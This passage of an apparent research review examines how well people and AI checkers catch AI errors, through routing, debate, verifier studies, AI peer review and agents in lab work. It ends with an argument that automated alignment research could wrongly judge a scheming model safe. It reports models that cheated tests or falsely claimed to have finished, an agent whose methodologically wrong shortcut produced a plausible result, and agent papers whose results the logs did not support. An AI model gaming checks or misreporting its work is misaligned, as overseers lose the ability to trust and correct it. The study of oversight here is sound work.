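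The choice of datasets is a more serious limit on what this evidence can show about where oversight is weakest. The researchers wanted tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so they accepted only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, and rejected several on which it scored about 96%. Most of their evidence therefore comes from tasks beyond what the AI can reliably do, by almost any user's standard. It shows that this help fails on those tasks, but not whether it fails more there than on tasks the AI does reliably or on tasks much further beyond its ability.

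### Choosing between the person and the model

People and models made different mistakes. Without help, people were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of items, and the reverse was true on 15.5%. An *oracle*, an imaginary judge that picks the right answer whenever either the people or the model have it, would score 78.0% with Sonnet, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone, and 76.6% with Gemini, compared with 63.4% for Gemini alone. People also complemented each model better than the other model did, since the correlation between people's errors and a model's was 0.41, while the correlation between the two models' errors was 0.60.

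This gain is smaller when the model helps people. With the candidates, people were right and Sonnet was wrong on about 7% of items, so even an oracle choosing between their answers and Sonnet's would reach only about 72%.

A real system has to estimate whether the person or the model is right, usually from confidence. Shi and colleagues tried three rules: take the more confident answer, hand the item to a person when the model's confidence falls below a threshold, or predict from both confidence scores which side is right. They applied these rules in 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, it scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the person and the model on that dataset. With all the test items pooled, the best rule beat Sonnet by about one point, while the oracle would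 have beaten Sonnet by twelve.

Sonnet's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.73 and Gemini's 0.68, so a right answer usually had a higher confidence score than a wrong one. But a router has to find items on which the person is more likely to be right than the model, and low confidence doesn't identify those reliably because many items that are hard for a model are also hard for people. When no more than three of Sonnet's five answers to a question agreed, and a person disagreed with Sonnet, the person was right more often on cultural questions (33 to 17) but less often on reasoning puzzles (11 to 17).

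Confident errors are the opposite problem. On the unsafe robot tasks, people could have corrected 39 of Sonnet's errors, but the rule kept Sonnet's answer each time because Sonnet had given the same wrong answer in all five tries. With Gemini, the fitted rules rarely used people. One chose the model every time, and another chose it on 98% of items. Confidence signals were not good enough here to determine when the system should use a person.

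One item shows how routing and assistance can work against each other. An AI trading agent bought shares after repeated insider tips and reported to its manager that the tips had played a part. According to the answer key, this report was not deceptive, and all three unassisted people agreed. Sonnet labeled it deceptive, but its confidence was low enough that a router would have passed the item to a person. All three people who saw Sonnet's candidates then called the report deceptive, although they were less sure than the unassisted group. Routing would have led to the correct answer if the router had passed on only the question.

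*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, also found little gain from combining human and AI judgements. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, but the combination improved on the AI alone by only 0.4 points.

### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports that routing and assistance both worked. An AI fact-checker and people who could search the web judged whether sentences from Gemini's answers to real users were accurate. The AI judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several people. It rated each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of ratings that agreed.

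Jain and colleagues gave people the 280 sentences on which this confidence was 62% or lower. The fact-checker judged 60.5% of them correctly and people judged 71.3% correctly, so letting people decide these sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The same figures imply that the fact-checker was right about 92% of the time on the remaining sentences, and people about 82%. The AI's accuracy was about 32 points lower on the sentences where it was less confident, while people's accuracy was only about 11 points lower.

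In this task, independent human judgement held up on items beyond what the AI could reliably do, and the AI's confidence showed roughly where that limit was. Neither was true in Shi and colleagues' experiment, where the models were wrong about a third of the time overall, often with full confidence, and items that were hard for a model were often hard for people too. Jain and colleagues may have overestimated the gain somewhat, because they chose the 62% threshold on the same data they used to measure it.

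They then varied how much of the fact-checker's work people saw on the doubtful sentences, with different people in each of ten groups. The group that saw its evidence, reasoning and verdict was about 86% accurate when the verdict was right, but significantly less accurate than unassisted people when it was wrong. Another group saw only the search results and the quotations the fact-checker had selected from web pages. When the fact-checker was right, this group scored 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for people without help. When it was wrong, the group scored 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, so seeing the evidence did not measurably reduce accuracy.

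When groups of people with this evidence decided the doubtful sentences, the combined system was right 91.3% of the time. That final test could include people from the earlier rounds, so practice may account for part of the improvement. In a later round, the accuracy of unassisted individuals on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped individuals, and showing them the full output with its confidence made them significantly less accurate.

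Evidence seems to help because people still have to reach their own conclusion, and it may be useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, by contrast, Sonnet's candidates gave people conclusions with little to check them against. Sonnet wrote its candidates for the factual questions without access to search, and they lowered people's accuracy by 26 points.

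But this remedy requires independent evidence. Unlike a historical date, a new derivation often has no sources written by somebody else to check it against. The only support for it may be the model's own reasoning, which is the kind of help that misled people when the verdict was wrong.

### Knowing that the model is sometimes wrong

A general warning does little to protect people from an AI's wrong answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told 192 people that a model was right most of the time but not always. Each person answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They first answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5 as much as they liked and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's direct answer was wrong on exactly one.

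People's accuracy rose from 55%, close to chance, to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting every answer the model gave. The model got 192 answers wrong, and people ended up right on 72 of those, so the miss rate, m, was about 62%. People also ended up wrong on about 18% of the questions the model got right. Because the model was right three times as often as it was wrong, they lost more by rejecting right answers than they gained by correcting wrong ones.

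Even the 72 successes overstate how well people detected errors. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40, about one in five of the errors people faced, they caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together by questioning it in different ways.

In a second experiment, people read long answers from GPT-4 and could research them online. Some also had guidance from GPT-4 on how to check its claims. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. If people mostly look for material that agrees with an answer, research can increase their trust in it without testing it.

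These results conflict with an earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people talking to a model did better than people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect many successful participants relied on their own knowledge when they had it and deferred to the model when they didn't. That strategy works only while people know things the model does not, so it gets less useful as models improve.

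### Arguments on both sides

*Debate* is a form of scalable oversight in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge, who may know less than either, decides between them. Its proponents hope that a false claim is easier to refute than to defend. Even if this is not always true, the judge hears two opposing answers instead of a single one to defer to.

Recchia and colleagues tested a simple version. Half of their participants read the model's best argument for each possible answer before questioning the model. This group moved less towards the model's own answer than the others, and was more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Overall, the group scored 73% and the others 69%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers found no sign that the arguments made people better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. People may have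 become more sceptical of everything the model said, which helps only where the model is often wrong.

The fact-checking experiment also included a one-round debate, with two traces that argued for opposite verdicts. The debate did not mislead people when the fact-checker was wrong, but it did not help them when the fact-checker was right. The debate's text was twice as long as the text in any other condition, and people may have ignored it.

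Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report a more favourable result. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects unfamiliar to most people, such as "mirror life", and recruited participants so that about half started with a false general belief about the subject. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of two specific claims, in three turns of at most 100 words. People's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read the debate. In another test, a single copy argued for one claim, chosen without regard to which was true, and people could ask it questions. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could be due to chance.

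Debate clearly moved people toward the correct answers, but it did not make them reliable judges. The debate group had started well below the 50% that guessing would have scored. Combining several judges' answers, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. People's confidence after the debate was a useful guide to whether they were right. People in the debate and deliberation groups were right 61.3% of the time overall, and 74.0% of the time when their confidence was at least 75 out of 100. An overseer could therefore use the confident verdicts and investigate the rest.

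These debates were about subjects outside the *judges'* competence. The researchers wrote both claims and assigned the true one to one of the debaters, so they knew one debater was right. On questions beyond what the model can reliably answer, both debaters might be arguing for wrong answers, or the debater with the right one might not know why it is right. Carro and colleagues cite earlier work in which debate helped when debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but did not consistently beat direct answers when they lacked that advantage. In one recent study they cite, debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at classifying answers. These conditions are most likely to hold on questions well within the model's ability.

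AI critics, which point out flaws in another model's output, have a similar record. As Jain and colleagues recount, OpenAI's CriticGPT found errors better than individual people did, but people working with it did no better than the critic alone. Reviewers may also ignore good criticism. In Dong and colleagues' experiment, teachers often objected to an AI judge's wrong score, but they rarely changed their own scores, whether the AI was right or wrong.

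### Errors that stronger models make

Another AI might be able to judge arguments that people can't. Carro and colleagues repeated their debates with AI judges and got mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports that Engels and colleagues compared several forms of oversight in four games, and that all of them succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the system.

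In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) examined separately whether checking gets harder when the problem is harder and when a stronger model wrote the answer. They had 15 models solve 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning, then had each model judge solutions from all 15. The verifier worked through each problem and solution without a reference answer, then judged the solution correct or incorrect.

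How often verifiers caught wrong solutions depended heavily on the strength of the model that wrote them. One verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The researchers used only problems that every model had gotten wrong at least once, so the gap did not arise because the stronger model failed on a different, harder set.

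Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make other obvious errors. Strong models made an early mistake, such as leaving out a case, and then reasoned consistently from it. The verifiers also accepted slightly more of the strong models' right answers, which suggests that the strong models' work looked more convincing whether or not it was right.

A rise from 32% to 83% in m, the share of errors that people miss, cancels much of the benefit of a better model. The undetected-error rate, u, falls only if the stronger model makes fewer than about two-fifths as many errors as the weaker one. This bears on the valley proposed in research on automated driving, where a better system can be more dangerous than a worse one. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study missed more of the better tool's errors, apparently because they relied on it more. But the verifiers in this experiment had no track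 record to go by, so the difference in the errors themselves was enough to raise m.

As problems got harder, verifiers accepted fewer right answers, but their rate of catching wrong ones showed no clear trend. Verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared the results. Their own solutions were more likely to be wrong on hard problems, so they rejected more right answers. In the hard group, the verifier's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of these rejections.

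A flat miss rate is evidence against a peak just past the boundary, in either m or u. But Zhou, Xu and colleagues measured a problem's difficulty by how many of the 15 models solved it, which could blur a peak near any one model's boundary. They also found that letting verifiers reason longer changed how well they caught errors, so the miss rate may not be flat for newer reasoning models.

People read the same solutions, with the same lack of surface clues, so their miss rate probably also rises as the model gets stronger. How steeply it rises is unknown, because no people took part. At least on the tasks Shi and colleagues used, a model's errors overlap less with people's errors than with another model's, so a person may notice an error that every AI verifier accepts. Combining different AI checkers helps for the same reason, as Litvak found with errors planted in psychology papers.

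### How much an AI reviewer checks

Even a capable checker has to spend time looking for errors. Lijo derives how long a rational reviewer should look and then tests the prediction on an AI. In the model, finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and a missed error takes up 600 minutes later. Checking is worthwhile only when more than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. Above that rate, the reviewer checks for longer as errors become more common, just enough to keep the rate of undetected errors (u) at 0.85%.

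This gives a plateau instead of a peak. A reviewer who believes errors are a tenth as common as they are would let every error through until 8.5% of drafts were wrong, and u would then stay at 8.5%. The plateau depends on errors being equally easy to find at every level of difficulty. If finding one took 20 minutes instead of five, the informed reviewer's plateau would rise to about 3.4%, so u would keep rising on tasks that get harder to check.

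Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed short financial briefs with nine figures each. Lijo planted errors in the briefs and told the model how often they occurred. The model could look up the true value of any figure, and Lijo counted the lookups. The prompt set the time lost at three minutes per lookup and ten hours per missed error, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile when more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

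| Stated error rate (true in each case) | What the reviewer did |
|---|---|
| 2% | Checked nothing in about three reviews out of four |
| 5% | Checked every figure in 54% of reviews |
| 10% or more | Checked every figure in every review |

The reviewer almost never made a partial check, although a single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors. A full check of nine lookups caught all of them. Combining the rates of checking with the stated error rates would give a u of about 1.5% at an error rate of 2%, a little over 2% at 5%, and zero from 10% upwards. This is a small peak close to the reliable range, as the claim predicts. The peak is only calculated, because there were almost no faulty drafts at the two lower error rates.

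The peak depends on the reviewer knowing the error rate. In another part of the experiment, 30% of the drafts were wrong, but Lijo told the reviewer that 3% were. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure, so it missed three-quarters of the errors. When told the true rate, it missed none. Adding an instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified did not solve the problem, because in 26 of 40 reviews the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and still checked nothing.

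Lijo warns that the experiment gives no direct evidence about people. The AI acted on costs stated in its prompt, while a person has to estimate them and may bear only part of the loss. But the stated rate had an effect in the same direction as in Dell'Acqua's experiment, where recruiters spent less time on each application when the instructions described their AI more favourably. The effect also illustrates how trust can carry over from easier tasks, since a 3% error rate on those tasks would be the wrong figure to give a reviewer of harder ones.

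The AI corrected the error in all 20 reviews in which it looked up a figure that exposed the error, but people are unlikely to match that. Some of the programmers whom Dissanayake and colleagues studied had evidence of a defect on their screens and did not see what it meant. For a human reviewer, u would therefore not drop to zero when checking begins, and it could rise again as the errors became harder to recognise.

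## Errors observed in research done with AI

Lijo could count the errors the reviewer missed because Lijo had planted every error in the briefs. In real research, nobody has a complete list of the errors, and an error enters the record only when somebody catches it. The record can therefore show what kinds of errors occur and how people found them, but not how many they missed. Suppose a laboratory has caught 20 errors in its AI's work. There were about 22 errors in all if its miss rate, m, is 10%, and 200 if m is 90%, but the record is the same in both cases. A laboratory that checks more carefully will also record more errors, so it may look worse than one that hardly checks.

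### A right answer from a wrong procedure

One partial solution is to watch AI do real laboratory tasks whose answers are already known. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh describe a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents such as Claude Code and Codex this way.

In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. Tracking software had estimated each fly's speed in every video frame. The laboratory normally averages the speeds for each fly, then averages those figures across the group. The agent produced a tidy file with values close enough to the right ones to pass.

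The team discovered only when they reviewed the agent's steps that the agent had used a single fly, one with plenty of labelled data, to represent all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, described the result as "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

Nobody could have found this fault by checking the number, because the number was fine. A test that scores only final answers would not count the fault in the error rate, e. But the same shortcut would give a wrong answer for any group in which the chosen fly was unusual. If flies' speeds follow a bell curve and the test allows an error of half a standard deviation, a randomly chosen fly's speed will pass about 38% of the time. The shortcut also discards the differences between flies, which a scientist needs to judge whether the light had any effect.

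The team had reason to read the agent's steps because their job was to evaluate agents. A biologist who only wanted the result would have seen the same plausible number but had less reason to check the steps.

A second task shows how a sensible check can miss an error. The agent had to label each moment of a fly's leg movement as "stance", when the foot is on the ground, or "swing", when it is in the air. As a first check, Ryo plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks; if they don't, something has already gone wrong.

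However, these labels only make sense while the fly is walking, so the agent also has to line up the leg data with a second file that records when the fly walks. Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one. If the agent moves data between them without allowing for this, every label shifts by one frame. The code still runs, the legs still alternate and the plot still looks plausible. Passi and Singh present this as a recurring risk, not as a specific error that the team caught.

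Hand-labelling a few frames in which a foot lands would probably expose the shift, but someone has to think of checking, as with the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment.

Reading everything an agent did is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a study in which a team of five agents had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. Reading them would take about half an hour, longer than most people would need to look up the birthplaces themselves.

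Passi and Singh argue, as Bainbridge did, that very reliable agents can be harder to oversee than unreliable ones because people become complacent. The fieldwork does not test this, since it does not compare how closely people watched better and worse agents.

### Who caught the errors in an X-ray experiment

Complete logs make it possible to see who notices an error first. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-Ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) describes three experiments in which one scientist worked with a team of AI agents and every message was saved. The team used intense X-rays at Brookhaven National Laboratory to map how tiny rods pack together in a thin film. A lead agent passed the scientist's aims on to four specialist agents, which ran the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and produced reports and plots.

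After more than 50 hours of active work, another AI searched the transcripts for every correction and traced who had introduced the error and who first caught it. The table gives the results for the specialist agents' errors.

| Experiment | Errors traced to specialist agents | Caught by the agent that made them | Caught by the lead agent | Caught by another specialist agent | Caught by the scientist |
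|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24 | 8 | 12 | 1 | 3 (12%) |
| Second | 64 | 14 | 31 | 11 | 8 (12%) |
| Third | 57 | 17 | 23 | 2 | 15 (26%) |

The scientist also caught 23%, 5% and 17% of the lead agent's errors. Across all three experiments, the scientist was the first to catch 53 of the 335 errors traced to an agent, or about 16%.

The scientist did not necessarily miss the other 84%. An agent may have corrected many of them before the scientist saw them, and between 32% and 41% of all corrections in each experiment only cleared up a mistaken belief, with nothing to fix. But the table leaves out errors that everyone overlooked, so it can't show whether oversight of this team was good or bad.

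People and agents seemed to notice different things. The agents usually diagnosed problems from code and logs, while the scientist often found them by looking at plots and asking whether the results made physical sense. Once, the scientist set the smallest distance between measurements to 0.01 mm and the lead agent confirmed the setting, but it never took effect, and a map showed the measurements still falling on a 0.05 mm grid. The scientist also noticed that measurements were drifting towards the wrong type of packing, and that the analysis had reported rod orientations where there was no valid signal.

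Errors of this kind might have reached the final results if the scientist had not caught them, because each agent's own part of the work appeared to be in order. The scientist caught 16% of the errors that were found, but this figure may understate the scientist's contribution because it counts these errors the same as minor ones, such as a misquoted file name.

The scientist also introduced 21 of the errors, including a wrong data folder and a value off by a factor of ten, and the agents caught 19 of them.

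The share of the specialist agents' errors caught by the scientist rose to 26% in the third experiment, which had the highest share of contributions about method and science rather than setting up the system. This is only weak evidence that the scientist is most useful where judgement matters, because it rests on 15 errors, one scientist and one instrument. The share of such contributions had also risen from 46% to 56% in the second experiment, without any change in the scientist's share of catches. The AI audit also made errors. A person checked 21 of its accounts of who had introduced, caught and fixed an error, and 18 were fully correct.

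Luthra and colleagues report that Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2026) found that failures in AI systems built to do whole research projects were often hard to detect from the manuscript alone and much easier with the full logs and code. Another study they describe, *Into the Unknown* (2026), found that most papers written by leading agents on open research problems reported results that could not be traced to the logs they supposedly came from.

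### Weaknesses in open-ended work

The fly task, the X-ray experiments and the calculation Schwartz supervised gave people something definite to check. Research is harder to check when people have to choose their own direction.

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own tasks in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026). None of the six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious fault in a model that has to check its own work.

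Graders gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average score of 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 an average 17 points higher, even though the two models roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmarks. Someone who used benchmark scores to decide how carefully to check each model would check both equally, and so would probably check GPT-6.2 Astra too little. This is similar to trusting a model on hard tasks because it did well on easier ones, except that the trust comes from published scores rather than the user's own experience.

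The graders noticed these weaknesses, which is some evidence against the idea that work beyond a model's reliable range usually fools people. But they were judging the sort of work that Epoch does every day, against a standard they knew well. A client might find nothing wrong with the same report. The test also does not show how many faults the graders missed.

### When the reviewer is wrong

A reviewer can also fail by rejecting good work. In *TheoPhysEval* (October 2026), Chandra and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert a day or less. The model got the final answer right on 49. Graders had first marked several of its answers wrong, but the errors turned out to be in the human solutions.

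Errors in an answer key distort measurements of oversight most where the model is most accurate. Suppose the key for 100 problems is wrong on four, and the model is wrong on two others. Six of the model's answers then disagree with the key, and four of those six are right. A perfect reviewer would reject two and accept four, and so would appear to miss 67% of the model's errors. If the model were wrong on 40 of the other problems instead of two, the same reviewer would appear to miss only 9%. A faulty key can therefore make oversight look weakest well within the range the model handles reliably, even if the reviewer makes no mistakes.

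AI audits also flag errors that don't exist. Durrett (November 2026) reports that specialists quickly rejected several of the errors that an AI audit had listed in astrophysics papers. Their speed is encouraging, but an author or editor without their knowledge might have taken much longer, or accepted the false findings.

Some AI audits of research have done well. *To Err Is Human* (2025) used an AI checker to look for objective mistakes in published AI research, and experts confirmed 263 of the 316 it flagged (83%). The checker proposed correct fixes for about three-quarters of the mistakes it identified. The Nature article *AI agents are checking the scientific literature* (2026) reports that agents have also become good at finding errors in decades-old papers and reference databases.

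Reviewers had missed the mistakes in these peer-reviewed papers, some of which were published decades ago, long before language models. Reviewers who miss an error in an AI-assisted paper might have missed it in any paper. Showing that AI makes oversight worse would require comparing AI-assisted papers with others, and none of the cases above does so.

### How well AI reviewers find errors

Known errors can be used to measure how often AI reviewers catch mistakes, though not how often people do. In 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* collected 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model of the time found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the problems it flagged were correct.

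AI reviewers have done much better in more recent tests, which used planted errors. They found the errors in Litvak's first test so easily that Litvak had to start again. The later version included missing information as well as inserted mistakes. One paper lost its statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. The weakest system caught only 30 of the 100 errors.

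Running the same model three times found no new errors, but adding a different model found some. Each model therefore seems to miss the same errors consistently rather than by chance, so a laboratory may gain very little from having the same model check its AI's work again.

GPT-5.5, the best of the systems, made 512 comments on the ten papers to catch its 71 errors, and the eleven systems together made 3,641 to catch 93. Even allowing for duplicates, someone using all eleven would have to sort through hundreds of comments on each paper. Litvak did not check how many comments were right, so the scores don't measure much of the work a human overseer would have to do.

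Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, also measured false alarms. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers, half on astrophysics and half on machine learning, and gave the AI reviewers clean copies too. They counted a flag on a clean copy as a false alarm if a panel of models judged it clearly wrong or a calculation showed that it was.

| Test | Errors | Found by the best single system | That system's flags that were wrong |
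|---|---|---|---|
| *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* | 91 real errors, various papers | 21% | 94% |
| Litvak | 100 planted, psychology | 71% | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 planted, astrophysics | 71% | 3% |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 planted, machine learning | 81% | 13% |

The jump from 21% to 70% or more is partly due to better models, but the errors also differ. Mistakes that led to retractions had already got past authors and journal reviewers, who had caught most of the easy ones. Planted errors have not been screened this way, so a current model would probably score lower on the real errors that remain in published papers than on planted ones.

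Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors at three levels, from subtle to blatant. Nearly every capable system caught fewer of the subtle ones, though the three strongest still caught between 57% and 73% of them. Mathematics caused the most false alarms. When the leading systems flagged a mathematical error, they were wrong 30% of the time on clean astrophysics papers and 67% of the time on machine-learning papers. At the higher rate, a scientist might reasonably stop reading the flags. A person checked the models' verdicts on planted errors for only one paper, and checked none of the false alarms.

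The same test shows that a reviewer that can check something does not always check it. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers, caught 29% of the astrophysics errors when the researchers asked only for a referee's report. It read each paper and replied without writing any scripts. With detailed instructions, it wrote 21 scripts and caught 61%, but it still never downloaded a cited paper and caught only 27% of the errors in how papers described their sources. Skepthical, a system built by the same researchers, is required to read the cited papers and caught 47% of those errors.

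### Comparing AI reviews with expert reviews

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) examined the criticisms reviewers raise on their own, rather than whether they find planted errors. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and related journals. Some of the criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from three AI models from late 2025.

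| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but more of their points were worth acting on. The comparison slightly favors the AI reviewers, because they could raise at most five points per paper, while the human reviewers had no limit and often added minor ones. The AI reviewers' typical faults were a poor grasp of a subfield's methods, losing track of material spread over several files, and overstating small issues.

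The experts who rated the criticisms were also fallible. Two experts rating the same criticism disagreed about 14% of the time on whether it was correct. That is more than twice the gap between GPT-5.2 and the best human reviewers.

About a quarter of the AI reviewers' points appeared in no human review, and experts judged 82% of these correct. So an AI reviewer can find real problems that every human reviewer of a paper missed or left out.

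The overlap between reviewers also gives a rough estimate of how much each one misses. If two reviewers work independently and all problems are equally easy to notice, the share of one reviewer's points that the other also raises estimates the share of all problems that the other finds. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake, by marking and releasing one catch and seeing what share of a second catch is marked. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a second human reviewer raised 25.8% of the first one's points. If those assumptions hold, one reviewer would find about a quarter of the problems, and three together would find about 59%.

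This estimate could be too high or too low. Some problems are obvious to everyone, which increases the overlap between reviewers and makes them look more thorough than they are. But reviewers don't write down everything they notice, and many criticisms are matters of opinion, so a point that only one reviewer raises is not always an error that the other missed. Even so, the estimate gives reason not to assume that human review without AI is close to complete.

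The method would be misleading if applied only to AI reviewers. When Kim and colleagues compared criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers, two AI reviewers made the same point in about 21% of comparisons, and two human reviewers did so in about 3%. Models with the same blind spots will often agree with each other, and a laboratory that took their agreement as a sign of thoroughness would conclude that few errors were left.

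## The argument about automating alignment research

Agreement between AI reviewers is most misleading where people have no other way to check a result. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute worry that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, could become such a case as AI agents do more of it. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that a company could become confident that a dangerous system is safe even if none of its research agents are trying to deceive anyone.

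### How a false assessment could come about

The argument concerns a plan in which a company uses its current agents, alongside human researchers, to study the next generation of agents. Each round ends with an *overall safety assessment*, an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not *scheming* (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, the company deploys the new agent, which then helps to assess the one after it.

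This plan fails if the current agents are scheming and sabotage the research. It also fails if nobody finds a way to align the next agent, but then the company at least knows that it has failed. Bowkis and colleagues set both cases aside and consider agents that make mistakes nobody notices. Their argument has four premises:

- A safety assessment depends on judgements that people get systematically wrong.
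- Agents trained on human judgement will make the same mistakes, and human reviewers will tend to accept them.
- Reviewers will find these mistakes harder to spot than the mistakes of human researchers.
- Later work usually exposes errors in science, but here the company may deploy a misaligned system before that happens.

They conclude that agents must do this kind of work well the first time, and that nobody yet has a reliable way to train them to do so.

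### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

The first premise depends on a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A *crisp task*, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria of success, so people can verify an answer and experts reliably agree on it. A *fuzzy task* lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about whether an answer is good.

The argument concerns hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Fuzziness alone does little harm. It is hard to specify what makes a picture a picture of a bus, for example, but people recognise buses easily, so they can check an AI that looks for them. Systematic flaws are harder to correct. A majority vote among ten reviewers removes most of their unrelated mistakes, but it keeps any mistake they all make. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed in the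 luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light, so polling more of them would not have corrected the error.

Alignment researchers face such a task whenever they interpret a test. They cannot safely test a powerful AI by giving it a real chance to do serious harm, so they use proxies, such as honesty tests, probes that read a model's internal activity, and experiments on models deliberately given a flaw. They then have to judge what the results imply about the system they care about. Choosing research directions and combining many findings into one assessment are also hard to supervise.

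Work that looks easy to check often depends on judgment calls. An agent that tests another model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for, what situations to set up, how to interpret the model's actions and how to present the results. A person can confirm that the agent's code runs correctly without noticing that it tests for the wrong thing.

### When every paper is right and the conclusion is wrong

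Errors can enter through a single piece of research. If the people who rate an agent's work favour a mistaken interpretation, the agent learns to produce it, and a later reviewer with the same bias approves it. Bowkis and colleagues also point to cruder failures in models from the spring of 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished in 29% of samples. Models may therefore misreport work they cannot do, but because the testers knew the tasks were impossible, the figures don't measure how often reviewers would be fooled.

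An assessment can also be wrong even when every paper behind it is right. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence against scheming but all assume the same theory of how agents behave. The effect is easy to calculate with invented numbers.

Suppose a company initially puts the chance that its new agent is scheming at 50%. Each paper reports a good result. If the theory is true, a scheming agent is half as likely as an honest one to produce that result. If the theory is false, both are equally likely to produce it, so the result isn't evidence either way. Each paper correctly states that the theory has a 10% chance of being false.

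One paper then multiplies the odds of scheming by 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.55. The theory is either true for all the papers or false for all of them, so *n* papers multiply the odds by 0.9 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.1, which never falls below 0.1. Treating the papers as independent would wrongly give 0.55ⁿ.

| Papers with good results | Chance of scheming if the papers were independent | Actual chance of scheming |
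|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 3 | 14% | 18% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 9.2% |
| 20 | 0.0006% | 9.1% |

After ten papers, the company believes the risk is about 1 in 400 when it is really about 1 in 11. Ten more papers of the same kind make the company much more confident but hardly reduce the risk. It would do better to study the theory. If it could halve its doubt about the theory from 10% to 5%, the first ten papers would bring the risk down to about 1 in 21.

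An auditor who checked these papers one by one would find an error rate, e, of zero. The miss rate, m, would be undefined, because there would be no errors to miss. Measures of oversight that count errors in individual outputs therefore cannot detect this failure unless they also count the final assessment as an output.

A company that knows about a shared assumption can allow for it, as in the last column. The danger comes from assumptions that nobody has noticed and from ones that stop being true. If a new agent learns to manipulate its own training, the arguments in all the papers that assumed it couldn't will fail together. The company could ask an agent to pick a few key papers, which would make the evidence easier to combine, but then it would have to trust the agent's choice.

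### Why AI errors might be harder to spot

Human researchers also share assumptions and make mistakes, so the argument needs a reason to expect AI research to be worse. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons.

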